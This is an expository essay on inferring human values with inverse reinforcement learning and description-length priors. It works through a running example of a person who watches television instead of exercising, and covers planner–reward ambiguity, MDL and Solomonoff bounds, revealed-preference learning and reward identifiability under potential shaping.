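# Identifying human values from behaviour with description-length priors

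## Behaviour, rewards, planners and description length

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what someone values from what they do. An observer records a person's choices and looks for a reward function that would explain them, where a reward function is a rule that gives a number to each situation and action. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out the problem for machine learning and identified its central difficulty, which is that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. Economists had worked on a closely related problem, dynamic discrete choice, since the 1980s, as Rawat and Rust (2026) recount in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that the standard models of the two fields are the same with suitable scaling.

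A description-length prior formalises Occam's razor by giving each candidate explanation a starting weight that decreases with the number of bits needed to write it down. Such priors have a strong record in the theory of prediction. Finding out what a person values is a different task, because two quite different sets of values can lead to the same predictions.

### One habit, three accounts

Nora, for example, says she wants to exercise but watches television every evening. Three accounts could explain this. On the television account, she likes television more than she would like being fit, so she is choosing well and what she says about exercise doesn't reflect her preferences. On the rest account, she wants rest after work, and television is the nearest way to get it. On the weak-will account, she wants to be fit, as she says, but gives in each evening to whatever is pleasant at the time.

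The television account follows what economists call the rational actor model, in which people have stable rewards and plan optimally. In *Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning with system 1 and system 2*, Peysakhovich contrasts this with the dual-system model, in which a fast, automatic system contributes to every decision. The weak-will account is closer to the dual-system model.

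Comparing the accounts requires a few terms. A state is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. Here, it is whether Nora is fit or unfit this evening. An action is something she can do, which here means watching television or exercising. As a simplification, suppose that an evening of exercise makes her fit the next evening and an evening of television leaves her unfit. The states, the actions and these rules for how states change make up the environment. A policy specifies what she does in every state, including states she seldom reaches. Nora's policy is to watch television whether she is fit or unfit, and an observer who has only met her when she was unfit knows half of it.

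The reward function gives her 1 point for an evening of television and 0 for an evening of exercise. Being fit adds b points to any evening, whichever she chooses. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards, so a reward n evenings away is multiplied by γⁿ. At γ = 0.9, a point that arrives in a week is worth about 0.48 tonight.

If Nora starts unfit, watching television every evening is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which comes to 10. Exercising every evening brings nothing tonight and b on each evening after, which comes to 9b with the same discounting. Television is therefore the better plan as long as b is below about 1.11. If b is 0, Nora's policy is optimal. If b is 2, exercise is worth 18, which is 8 more than her policy. That difference is her regret, the value of the best policy for her true reward minus the value of the policy she follows.

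*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) defines a planner as a map that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner represents all of a person's rationality, biases and errors. The television account combines a reward with b = 0 and a planner that finds the best policy. The weak-will account combines a reward with b = 2 and a planner that chooses whichever action gives the most reward tonight. Each combination is called a planner–reward pair, or a decomposition of the policy. Both pairs produce television in both states, so both fit Nora's behaviour exactly.

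Most IRL methods fix a planner beforehand rather than search over planners. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) call this assumed link between reward and behaviour a behavioural model, and they find that most methods in use assume either perfect optimality or some noisy version of it. Under a popular noisy version, Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an action rises exponentially with its long-run value. With moderate noise (a scaling parameter of 1), Nora watches television on 73% of evenings if she cares nothing for fitness, and on 31% if b = 2.

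After thirty evenings of television in a row, an observer who trusts that model puts the odds against b = 2 at more than a hundred billion to one. If the weak-will account is true, the observer is wrong, and every further evening makes the error look better supported. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman challenge the usual assumption that choices are roughly optimal. Assuming a specific bias instead is also risky. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, Shah and colleagues (2019) warn that the wrong model of a person's failings can lead to arbitrarily bad results.

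### Why infer a reward at all

Someone who only wanted to forecast Nora's evenings could write down "television" and stop. Her values would add nothing.

They start to matter when the aim is to help Nora do better than she does. An assistant that copied her perfectly would switch the television on. Paul Christiano, in a post on what he calls the easy goal inference problem, points out that the usual standard in machine learning, under which a more accurate model is a better model, leads only to mimicking the person. To improve on her choices, the assistant needs an account of which ones are mistakes. If b is 2, getting her out of the door every evening recovers 8 points. If b is 0, the same push replaces a life she values at 10 points with one she values at 0.

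Rewards also carry over to circumstances that nobody has yet observed, where records of past behaviour may be of little use. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied too little for past data to show the effect of a cut. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated Danish car owners' preferences, then computed how those owners would behave under other tax rates. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol would make most citizens better off, increase revenue and reduce emissions. Judging welfare requires knowing people's preferences in any case, and a summary of purchases does not contain them. In a much larger application, a team working with Google Maps data inferred a 360-million-parameter route preference function from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes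 by 16 to 24%.

Ng and Russell defended the idea by arguing that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). That is true of the right reward function. Skalse and Abate note that for pure imitation it hardly matters whether the inferred reward is the right one, so long as it helps to reproduce the behaviour. It matters a good deal for helping a person or predicting what they will do under new rules.

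### Too little data, and data of the wrong kind

An observer may be unable to tell which account of Nora is true, either because they have not watched for long enough or because what they are watching could never settle the question, however long they watched.

Two hypotheses are observationally equivalent for a given data source when they assign the same probability to every observation the source can produce. It follows, as Kang states, that if two reward functions lead to the same distribution of data, no estimation method that uses only those data can distinguish them, however large the sample. A reward function is identifiable when unlimited data from the source would determine it, up to differences that do not matter for the purpose at hand.

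That last qualification matters because some ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every number in Nora's reward function doesn't change her preferences, so it doesn't matter that an observer can't infer the scale from how she spends her evenings. Skalse and Abate account for this by defining ambiguity relative to what a given use can tolerate. An observer who only wants the best policy can accept any reward function that has the same best policies as the true one.

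Behaviour normally leaves rewards ambiguous because a reward function contains more unknowns than a policy can determine. With two states and two actions, Nora's reward function consists of four numbers. If she chooses with some randomness, her policy consists of only two numbers, the probability that she watches television when unfit and the probability that she does so when fit. Rawat and Rust make the same count for the general case and find that there are always more rewards than the policy can determine, unless the observer adds outside assumptions.

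Full knowledge of an agent's mechanism does not necessarily identify its reward function either. Armstrong's post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes a machine that presses button B(0) until an outsider presses a button marked X, then presses B(1) until the outsider presses X again, and so on until it shuts off. That is its entire algorithm. One natural reward function counts presses of B(0), another counts presses of B(1), and a third counts presses of whichever button X currently selects. The outsider is giving instructions under the third function but sometimes interfering under the first two. Christiano's easy problem has the same form, with a human in place of the machine. The task is to find a reasonable account of what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what that person would do after any sequence of observations. He called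 it easy because all the practical obstacles are gone, but he judged it wide open.

### Length in bits as a prior

When several hypotheses fit the data, we may still be able to choose between them by preferring shorter ones. The description length of a hypothesis is the number of bits needed to state it in some fixed language. The most general version is Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that outputs the object. A year with television every evening has a small K, because a short program can print the same word 365 times. If Nora instead tossed a coin each evening, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than a list of the results, and K will be close to 365 bits or more.

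Lengths can be turned into a prior by giving each hypothesis h the weight 2 to the power of −K(h). If no valid program is the beginning of another valid program, these weights add up to at most 1 by Kraft's inequality, so they can serve as probabilities. Grünwald and Vitányi, in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, call the resulting distribution "a rigorous form of Occam's razor". Each bit saved doubles the weight, so a hypothesis ten bits shorter than its rival starts with 1,024 times the rival's weight.

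Bayes's rule then multiplies the prior by the probability that the hypothesis gives to the data. Taking logarithms to base 2 and changing the sign turns the product into a sum:

K(h) − log₂ P(data | h)

The left-hand term is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis h. The other is the number of bits needed to encode the data using h. An observation to which h gave probability 1 needs no bits, and one to which it gave probability ½ needs one bit. The minimum description length (MDL) principle, in its idealised form, is to choose the hypothesis with the smallest total. Vitányi and Li (2008) derive it from Bayes's rule in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, and add a condition, roughly that the data should look like a typical sample under every hypothesis considered. In value inference, h will often be a planner–reward pair, and its length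 is that of the shortest program that outputs both parts.

Description lengths depend on the choice of language, but only to a limited extent. Kolmogorov, Chaitin and Solomonoff independently proved in the 1960s that the lengths any two general-purpose programming languages assign to an object differ by at most a constant, which is the same however long the object is (Grünwald, *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*). Hutter, in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, adds that this constant is of reasonable size for reasonable languages.

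However, as *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) explains, an additive constant in the description length becomes a multiplicative factor in the prior, so a difference of twenty bits changes the prior by a factor of about a million. Grünwald concedes that the theorem offers little guidance when the sample is small. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that someone set on a particular answer could choose a language that makes the constant arbitrarily large. Accumulating evidence can readily overcome a factor of a million, but the factor remains permanently if no evidence bears on the question.

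### Candidates that differ in their predictions, and candidates that do not

How much a description-length prior can do for Nora's observer therefore depends on how the rival accounts relate to what she might do.

Some candidates predict different choices. The television account and the rest account both predict television after a working day, so a hundred such evenings leave their relative weights unchanged. After a day off, when Nora is not tired, the television account still gives television a probability close to 1, while the rest account might give it one half. Each time she watches on such an evening, the television account gains about one bit on the rest account, so ten such evenings would offset a description ten bits longer. If she goes out dancing instead, the television account loses much of its weight. The penalty for a longer description applies only once, which is why general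 theorems can bound the total prediction error during learning. But the weights shift only on evenings when the accounts predict differently, and an observer who visits only on weekdays could go years without seeing one.

Other candidates cannot be told apart even though they share a known planner. Suppose the observer knows for certain that Nora plans perfectly. Rewards with b = 0 and b = 1 both make television the best choice in both states, so her evenings take the same number of bits to encode under either reward, and the ratio of the two rewards' probabilities stays at its prior value however many evenings are observed. A change in the environment could separate them. Suppose a new kind of workout made Nora fit for good after one session. One evening of exercise followed by television in good health would be worth 18 to her if b = 1 and 9 if b = 0, while carrying on as before would be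 worth 10 in either case. She would exercise if b = 1 and stay on the sofa if b = 0, so the observer could tell the two rewards apart after a single evening.

Changing the environment no longer helps to identify the reward once the planner is also unknown. In one version of the weak-will account, Nora's planner chooses whatever gives the most reward tonight. Suppose Nora is offered a programme tomorrow that she would enjoy three times as much, on condition that she gives up tonight's. That planner would refuse, so her acceptance would rule it out. But the observer could replace it with a planner that looks ahead for television and ignores fitness. Combined with a reward with b = 2, this planner makes exactly the same choices in every possible environment as a perfect planner with b = 0.

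Repairs of this kind are always available. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces the policy from the reward, since the planner can ignore its input and return the policy. They compare this ambiguity with two milder kinds that Amin and Singh distinguished in 2016. The first is the freedom to rescale a reward or add a constant to it, which is harmless. The second can be resolved by watching an optimal agent in enough different environments. The ambiguity between planner and reward need not be harmless or resolvable in this way. It also allows degenerate pairs, such as a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that merely lists what Nora does, and that pair may have one of the shortest descriptions of all. An observer deciding whether to interrupt her programme would then have to rely on the lengths of the descriptions or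 on some assumption about what counts as a mistake.

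## How much data is needed when candidates predict different choices

When the true account has a longer description than its rival, the number of observations needed to make up for the extra length depends on how much longer the description is, and on how often and by how much the two accounts' predictions differ.

### Two-part codes

Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, trace the minimum description length principle to a 1978 paper by Jorma Rissanen, who coined the name and analysed the simplest version, the two-part code. For Nora, the first part is a hypothesis about how she chooses, and the second is the record of her evenings, encoded using that hypothesis. "Nora tosses a coin" takes few bits to state but does not shorten the record. A hypothesis that lists all her evenings leaves nothing more to encode, but it is as long as the record. The hypothesis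 that gives the shortest total description usually lies between these two.

The only sensible code length for the data given a hypothesis h is −log₂ P(data | h). Grünwald shows in *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* that any other choice can make MDL prefer a false hypothesis to a true one, however much data arrives. Any code for the hypotheses themselves works in the long run, provided it stays the same as the data grow. Otherwise, an observer could keep redesigning the code to give short codewords to hypotheses that memorise the data so far, and would never stop overfitting.

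With a fixed code, two-part MDL is consistent for a wide range of models. That is, if one of the candidates is true and has a finite length, with probability 1 there is a sample size beyond which MDL always selects it. That sample size depends on the code and on the true candidate, so Nora's observer can't work out how long to wait from consistency alone.

Any number in a hypothesis, such as the value b of being fit, also has to be stated to some chosen precision. With n observations, rounding to steps of about 1/√n loses very little and takes roughly ½ log₂ n bits per number, which is 3.6 bits after 150 evenings. According to *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026), the choice of precision affects the trade-off, and two-part codes are generally not the most efficient codes.

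Given a prior based on length, MDL picks the single most probable hypothesis. A full Bayesian instead keeps every candidate and averages their predictions, weighting each by its current probability. This average, called the Bayesian mixture, can learn to predict much faster than MDL.

### The cost of a longer description

Suppose the observer knows that Nora is Boltzmann-rational with a scaling parameter of 1, and is considering two values for b. If b is 0, she watches television on 73% of evenings. If b is 2.22, she watches on 27% and exercises on the rest. Assume that the true value is 2.22, and that the true hypothesis is 100 bits longer than the other because it also includes a description of what fitness does for her.

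Each evening of exercise is 2.7 times as probable under the true hypothesis as under the rival, which adds log₂ 2.7, or about 1.44 bits, to the true hypothesis's score. Each evening of television subtracts the same amount. Because exercise is more common, the true hypothesis gains on average 0.73 × 1.44 − 0.27 × 1.44 bits, or about 0.67 bits, per evening, so it overcomes its 100-bit disadvantage in about 150 evenings.

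A true hypothesis that is d bits longer than a false rival generally becomes more probable than the rival after about d/D observations, where D is the average number of bits by which an observation favours the true hypothesis. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is never negative, and it is zero only when both hypotheses give every outcome the same probability, so observations favour the true hypothesis on average over any rival that predicts differently.

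The figure of 150 evenings is only an average, because Nora's choices are partly random. After 150 evenings, the running total typically fluctuates by about 16 bits, and the true hypothesis is about as likely to be behind as ahead. For a 98% chance that it leads, the observer needs about 205 evenings.

D also depends on which hypothesis is true, because data rule out an overconfident false hypothesis faster than a vague one. For example, the television account might give television a probability of 99% on Nora's days off, and the rest account 50%. If the television account is true, it gains 0.92 bits an evening on average and needs 109 evenings to make up 100 bits. If the rest account is true, it needs only 43, because every evening Nora spends on something else lowers the television account's score by 5.6 bits relative to the rest account's.

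Small differences in prediction take much longer to detect. If the true probability of television is 73% and the rival hypothesis gives 72%, making up 100 bits takes about 280,000 evenings. This hardly matters for forecasting, because an observer who backs the wrong hypothesis is off by only one percentage point.

Rare differences are more worrying because they take much longer to detect. Suppose the two hypotheses agree except on one evening in a thousand, such as when a friend of Nora's is ill, and that on those evenings they again give 73% and 27%. D falls to 0.00067 bits, and making up 100 bits takes about 150,000 evenings, or 410 years. Only 150 of those evenings are informative, so an observer who could arrange informative evenings would again need only 150. If the hypotheses never differ, D is zero and the longer one stays 100 bits behind permanently.

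### Ruling out every short rival

So far we have considered only one alternative to the true hypothesis. But a description language contains an enormous number of short hypotheses, and a few of them may fit the record by chance. Blumer and colleagues addressed this problem in *Occam's razor* (1987) by proving that any efficient method of finding a nearly shortest hypothesis consistent with the data is also an efficient method of learning, meaning that its predictions will probably be approximately correct.

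The number of examples required follows from a counting argument. Suppose that Nora follows some fixed rule without exception, that situations arrive independently from a fixed distribution, and that the observer has found a rule of at most K bits that agrees with all n choices so far. Any rule that is wrong in more than a fraction ε of situations has a chance of at most (1 − ε)ⁿ of agreeing with n choices, and this is less than e^(−εn). At most 2ᴷ rules have descriptions of K bits or fewer, if no description is the beginning of another. The chance that any bad rule on this list has survived is therefore at most 2ᴷ × e^(−εn). For this to be no more than δ, it is enough to have

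n = (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

An observer needs about 70,000 choices to be 95% confident of an error below 1% if the person's rule takes 1,000 bits to describe. If the rule takes a million bits, the length of some 20,000 words of plain text, the observer needs 69 million. At a hundred recorded choices a day, collecting the data would take about two years for the shorter rule and 1,900 years for the longer one. The 95% confidence requirement accounts for only 300 of the 70,000 choices.

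Occam theorems assume noiseless, independent and identically distributed samples, as *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* makes clear. Nora's evenings meet neither condition, because she is inconsistent and whether she is fit tonight depends on what she did yesterday. Inconsistency alone raises the bound from 70,000 to about 3.5 million, since the corresponding bound for noisy choices has 2ε² in place of ε.

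A rule with an error rate below 1% can still be wrong about every evening on which a friend is ill, since those evenings make up only 0.1% of the total. To guarantee that the rule is right on at least half of them, the observer would have to set ε at 0.0005, which would require 1.4 million choices even without noise.

Cosma Shalizi, in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), disputes the common idea that results of this kind explain or prove Occam's razor. The counting argument relies on the number of rules on the list and on the observer having fixed the list before seeing the data, not on the rules being short. If the observer drew up a list of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ very long programs at random in advance, any program on it that fitted the data would have the same guarantee. The bound therefore gives the amount of data needed to learn people's actual rules if those rules are short, but it is no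 evidence that they are.

### How much error a learner makes in total

Ray Solomonoff proved a bound that does not require choices to be independent or noiseless. Each evening, the observer uses the Bayesian mixture to assign a probability to each of Nora's possible actions. The error for that evening is the sum of the squared differences between these probabilities and the true ones. If the true hypothesis has prior weight w, the expected total error over all evenings is at most ln(1/w), which is about 0.69K for a hypothesis of K bits.

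A 100-bit hypothesis therefore allows a total squared error of at most 69, however many evenings there are. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, use this to show that the expected number of large errors is finite. In the 100-bit case, the mixture's probabilities will be off by more than 0.1 on an average of at most about 6,900 evenings. The proof requires the true distribution to be among the candidates, but predictions can still be good if a candidate is close enough to it.

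The theorem limits the total error but not when it occurs. In the earlier example, two hypotheses differ only when a friend is ill, and nearly all the prior weight is on the false one. Until the true hypothesis catches up in weight, the mixture makes a squared error of about 0.43 on each evening when the friend is ill. Over 150 such evenings the error adds up to 64, nearly the full 69 that the bound allows. Nora's observer could therefore mispredict this kind of evening for four centuries and still satisfy Solomonoff's bound.

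Two-part MDL has a much weaker guarantee than the mixture. For a version that finds the shortest description of the record together with each possible next action, Poland and Hutter prove that the total error is at most 1/w + ln(1/w). For a 10-bit hypothesis, this bound is about 1,031, compared with 7 for the mixture. For a 100-bit hypothesis, it is about 10³⁰.

One of their examples, adapted to Nora, shows how MDL can do this badly. In it, 1,000 candidates have equal prior weight. Under the true one, she watches television every evening. Under each of the other 999, she watches until a particular evening, different for each candidate, and exercises from then on. For 999 evenings in a row, one surviving candidate predicts that she will switch to exercise that night. Each time, describing the record plus another evening of television takes exactly as many bits as describing the record plus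 an evening of exercise, so MDL gives each a probability of one half.

The mixture weighs the one candidate that predicts exercise against all the surviving candidates that predict television, and initially gives exercise a probability of 1 in 1,000. Its total squared error over the period is about 1.3, compared with about 500 for MDL.

Some slow cases are less serious. When the candidates are biased coins and the true coin is fair, MDL's total error can also be roughly proportional to 1/w, but it builds up from very small errors over an extremely long time, which Poland and Hutter consider tolerable in practice. For independent observations, other researchers have proved that the error falls quickly if the prior weights shrink fast enough. The example with 1,000 candidates shows that such results need at least one extra assumption when observations depend on one another, as Nora's do.

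An observer who only wants forecasts should therefore average over accounts of Nora. The theorems don't directly help identify what she values, because they depend on a hypothesis only through the probabilities it gives to actions. The television account and the weak-will account share a policy, so the mixture adds their weights together, and its prediction errors can shrink to zero without any change in the odds between the two accounts.

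### Learning from purchases

In work on revealed preference, economists have studied a version of the problem in which the data are a consumer's purchases at various prices. The classic question is whether any utility function, which assigns a value to each bundle of goods, could explain the purchases. Afriat showed in the 1960s that if any increasing utility function explains a finite set of purchases, then so does one that is concave and made up of flat pieces. Finding an explanation of past purchases is therefore fairly easy.

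Predicting the next purchase is harder. Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2012), in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference*, point out that the standard methods produce utility functions as long to describe as the purchases themselves, and so tend to overfit. A two-part code that used these functions would be no shorter than a list of the purchases. Beigman and Vohra proved in 2006 that if the observer assumes only that the buyer prefers more to less, no finite number of purchases guarantees useful predictions for every distribution of prices. This is still true if the observer also assumes that utility is concave, but a finite number is enough if the utility functions also meet a "bounded-jump" condition.

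This is consistent with the Occam bound, which gives a finite number of examples for each description length K. A class as broad as Beigman and Vohra's contains utility functions of every length, so no single number of examples is enough for all of them.

Zadimoghaddam and Roth obtained a definite number for how much data is needed by assuming linear utility, under which each good has a fixed value per unit. Their consumer always buys the best bundle she can afford, and her budget and the prices come from a fixed distribution. The algorithm compares goods in pairs. If apples cost twice as much as pears and she buys a larger share of the available apples than of the available pears, then apples must be worth at least twice as much to her per unit. Each purchase can tighten the limits on the ratio between two values, and the algorithm can use any set of values within those limits to predict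 her choices.

For n goods, the algorithm needs on the order of n² ln(n²/δ)/δ purchases to have a probability of 1 − δ of reaching an accuracy of 1 − δ. With ten goods and δ at 5%, this is about 15,000 purchases, ignoring a constant factor. In *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences*, Balcan, Daniely and colleagues (2014) reduced the requirement to the order of n/ε for an error rate of ε, and proved that no method can improve on this rate. For ten goods and a 5% error rate, this is about 200 purchases, ignoring constants and logarithms.

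The form of the utility function can matter more than the number of goods. Balcan and colleagues find that if a consumer wants goods only in fixed proportions, like a cook following a recipe, the number of purchases needed does not grow with the number of goods.

These results all assume that the consumer makes no mistakes, except for an extension by Balcan and colleagues to consumers whose purchases fit a linear utility function most of the time. A prediction succeeds if, at prices like those already observed, the predicted bundle is as good for the consumer as the one she would choose, so the results don't guarantee that the observer recovers her utility function. If apples have never cost more than three times as much as pears, the observer may predict every purchase correctly without knowing whether apples are worth four times as much to her as pears or forty times as much. Balcan and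 colleagues do recover the function exactly in a separate setting where a seller sets the prices. The number of price settings required is roughly proportional to the number of goods times the number of bits in each value.

### Recovering the preference itself

In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019) study the harder problem of recovering a person's whole preference ordering. An experimenter, Alice, offers a subject, Bob, a long series of choices between two alternatives. The question is when Alice's estimate must approach Bob's true preference over all alternatives, including those she has never offered him.

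She has to restrict the candidates because if Bob were indifferent between all alternatives, he could have made any choices. The central restriction is local strictness. If Bob finds x at least as good as y, there must be alternatives x′ and y′, arbitrarily close to x and y respectively, such that he strictly prefers x′ to y′. This rules out broad regions of indifference.

The class of candidates must also be closed, which means that a sequence of candidates cannot converge to a preference outside the class. Suppose the alternatives are the numbers from 0 to 1 and Bob prefers larger ones. A rival preference ranks 0 equal to 1, falls steeply to its lowest point at 0.001, and rises steadily from there. If Alice offers only numbers of at least 0.001, the rival fits Bob's choices perfectly. If she tries smaller positive numbers, another rival with an even steeper fall will fit. In an unrestricted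 class, she would therefore never learn how Bob feels about 0 without offering it.

Chambers and colleagues prove that if the class is closed and locally strict, and Alice's questions eventually cover the alternatives densely, then every sequence of preferences consistent with Bob's answers converges to the same limit. If Bob chooses according to a preference in the class, the limit is that preference. They extend this to cases where Bob makes mistakes, provided he is always more likely to choose the alternative he prefers. In those cases, Alice draws the alternatives at random and picks the candidate that disagrees with the fewest of his choices. She doesn't need to know how often he errs.

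The number of questions sufficient to estimate Bob's utilities can grow very quickly as the permitted error, η, shrinks. For preferences over lotteries with d prizes, it grows as (1/η)^(8(d − 1)) if Bob's chance of choosing correctly stays a fixed margin above one half. With three prizes, halving η multiplies the number by 65,536. This factor can rise to about a million if Bob makes more mistakes when the lotteries are closer in value. These are upper bounds, and Alice may need far fewer questions in practice.

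In Nora's case, the weak point is the assumption about mistakes. If the weak-will account is true, she chooses against her own preference more than half the time. Looking for the fewest disagreements then misleads Alice, just as trusting the Boltzmann model misleads Nora's observer.

### Inferring rewards from demonstrations

The studies of purchases and lotteries treat each choice separately, but IRL has to allow for choices that change later situations, as Nora's do. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features and that the person maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. The bonus makes choices noisy, much as in Boltzmann rationality. The data are n trajectories, each a record of behaviour from start to finish.

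They prove that the squared error in the estimated weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and so does the gap in predicting trajectories between the learned policy and the best policy that any weights could produce. Earlier bounds on the policy's gap shrank only as 1/√n, so reducing the bound to a tenth took a hundred times as much data, rather than ten times as much. Earlier guarantees for the weights also required trajectories that covered the states evenly, which the new proof does not require.

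With d features and n trajectories, the expected squared error is about d/n for large n if the model is correct, the environment is deterministic and the bonus has a coefficient of 1. For example, the error is about 0.01 with ten features and 1,000 trajectories. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove a lower bound of the same order for this setting, so no method can improve on this rate.

However, the error in these results is weighted by how much each feature affects behaviour in the environment. The total error can be small even if a feature that barely influences what Nora does on ordinary evenings is poorly estimated, and that feature could matter a great deal elsewhere. The result for the weights also assumes that any change to them would alter behaviour at least slightly. If no set of weights reproduces how Nora chooses, the estimate converges at the same rate to the set that fits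 best, which may not resemble her values.

The observer does not always need to recover the reward. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) allows the reward to take any form, but keeps the same model of noisy choice and assumes a known discount factor. It shows that the logarithm of each action's probability can replace that action's reward when comparing policies in the same environment. The errors in the paper's estimates of these comparisons shrink in proportion to 1/√n.

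Suppose Nora chooses in this noisy way and b is 2, so she watches television on 31% of evenings and exercises on 69%. The natural logarithms of these probabilities differ by 0.8 in favour of exercise. Adding up 0.8 for every evening, with a discount factor of 0.9, gives 8, which is exactly how much better exercising every evening is for her than watching television every evening. The observer has found this without learning whether she values being fit or simply enjoys the exercise. Many reward functions would have led her to behave in the same way, so van der Laan and colleagues have to add a normalisation, such as a reward of zero for one chosen action in every state, to recover a particular one.

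## Rewards that the same behaviour can never tell apart

Suppose the observer knows Nora's planner and her whole policy, meaning the exact probability of each action in each state. Watching her for longer would add no information, yet many rewards would still fit. Ng and Russell gave the simplest example, a reward that is the same for every state and action. It makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with anything a person might do.

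### What each model of choice leaves open

If Nora plans perfectly, her choices show only that television is at least as good as exercise in each state. Skalse and Abate show how to construct every reward that shares a given set of best actions. In Nora's case, we can pick any long-run value for being fit and any for being unfit. We then set the reward for each best action so that this reward, plus the discounted value of the next state, equals the value picked for the present state. Every other action can have any reward that makes its total lower than that value. This allows a region of possible rewards, because Nora's choices give only inequalities.

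The constant reward also fits unless the observer assumes something about how Nora breaks ties. If every action is equally good and she breaks ties in favour of television, she behaves just like someone who prefers it. Skalse and Abate prove that optimal behaviour reveals the full set of optimal policies only if the person takes each optimal action some of the time.

We can learn more from noisy choices, because their probabilities depend on how much better one action is than another. Under Boltzmann rationality, the probabilities depend on what each action would be worth if Nora planned perfectly from tomorrow on. Under maximum-entropy choice, which adds a bonus for randomness, she takes her own future randomness into account. The two models can produce different policies from the same reward, although they agree for Nora.

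Skalse and Abate find that both models leave the same ambiguity, which has two parts. The first is potential shaping, which moves reward between the present and the future. The second arises if the reward can depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action. Behaviour then depends only on the average reward over possible next states, so the observer can't tell how the reward is divided among them. The scale of the reward is not ambiguous if the observer knows the noise level, because doubling every reward would make Nora's choices more consistent.

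This ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. Skalse and Abate prove that neither kind of change affects how a reward ranks policies, so an observer who picks the wrong reward from the set would still give Nora the right advice about her evenings as they are now.

### The rewards behind a noisy policy

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out every reward that could lie behind a given policy under maximum-entropy choice. Let v(s) be the long-run value of being in state s, including the bonus for randomness, and let λ be the size of that bonus. The value of an action is its reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads, averaged over the possible next states s′:

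Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[v(s′)]

The best policy then chooses each action with probability

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − v(s)) / λ)

Taking logarithms, substituting for Q and rearranging gives the reward:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

The observer knows everything on the right-hand side except v. Cao and colleagues prove that v can be any function of the state, and that each choice of v gives exactly one reward.

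To prove this, they pick v, compute the reward from the formula, and show that the long-run values under that reward equal v. Let g be the difference between those values and v, divided by λ. The equations for the values imply that the minimum of g is at least γ times itself. No negative number satisfies this when γ is below 1, so g is never negative. A similar argument shows that g is never positive, so g is zero everywhere.

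This leaves one free number per state. One of Nora's two free numbers only moves the whole reward up or down, which is harmless. The other determines how much she cares about being fit.

If b is 2 and λ is 1, she exercises on 69% of evenings. Setting v to 0 in both states gives the log-probabilities that van der Laan and colleagues use in place of the reward. Under these, she enjoys exercise more than television and doesn't care about being fit. Setting v to 2 when she is fit and 0 when she is unfit gives back her original reward, apart from a constant, with television 1 point more enjoyable than exercise and being fit adding 2 points. Any value of b fits her behaviour if television is 0.9b − 0.8 points more enjoyable than exercise.

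Rawat and Rust call the log-probability reward a trivial estimator because it fits any policy perfectly. It gives every state the same value, so looking ahead makes no difference. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods tacitly assume that the person doesn't look ahead.

Changing from one choice of v to another is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. It takes a function Φ of the state, called a potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a sequence of states, the potential added on arriving in a state is subtracted when the person leaves it, so only the starting state's potential remains. This changes every policy's value from that state by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

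Kang credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar with proving in 2002 that, when the discount factor and beliefs about how states change are fixed, two rewards produce the same noisy choices only if they differ by a potential.

### Home and café

Potential shaping can do harm once the environment changes. Suppose a person moves between home and a café. In either place, "stay" keeps her where she is and "go" takes her to the other. She gets 1 point for each step she spends in the café and nothing at home, and her discount factor is 0.9. Her best plan is to go to the café and stay there, which is worth 10 points if she starts in the café and 9 if she starts at home.

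We can shape the reward with a potential of 0 at home and 10 at the café. Going to the café then gains 0.9 × 10 = 9 points. Staying there gives 1 + 9 − 10 = 0 points, and leaving gives 1 − 10 = −9.

| State and action | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Home, stay | 0 | 0 |
| Home, go | 0 | 9 |
| Café, stay | 1 | 0 |
| Café, go | 1 | −9 |

The shaped reward leads to the same best plan as the original reward, and to the same choice probabilities if her choices are noisy, even though it looks like the reward of someone who loves setting out for the café and is indifferent to being there.

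Suppose the two actions at home then swap effects, so that "stay" leads to the café and "go" leaves her at home. Under the original reward, she should now choose "stay". Under the shaped reward, she should choose "go" at every step, collecting 9 points each time for a total value of 90. Someone already in the café should accept a loss of 9 points to leave. An assistant that used the shaped reward would keep her at home for good, and she would get none of the 9 points available under her true reward.

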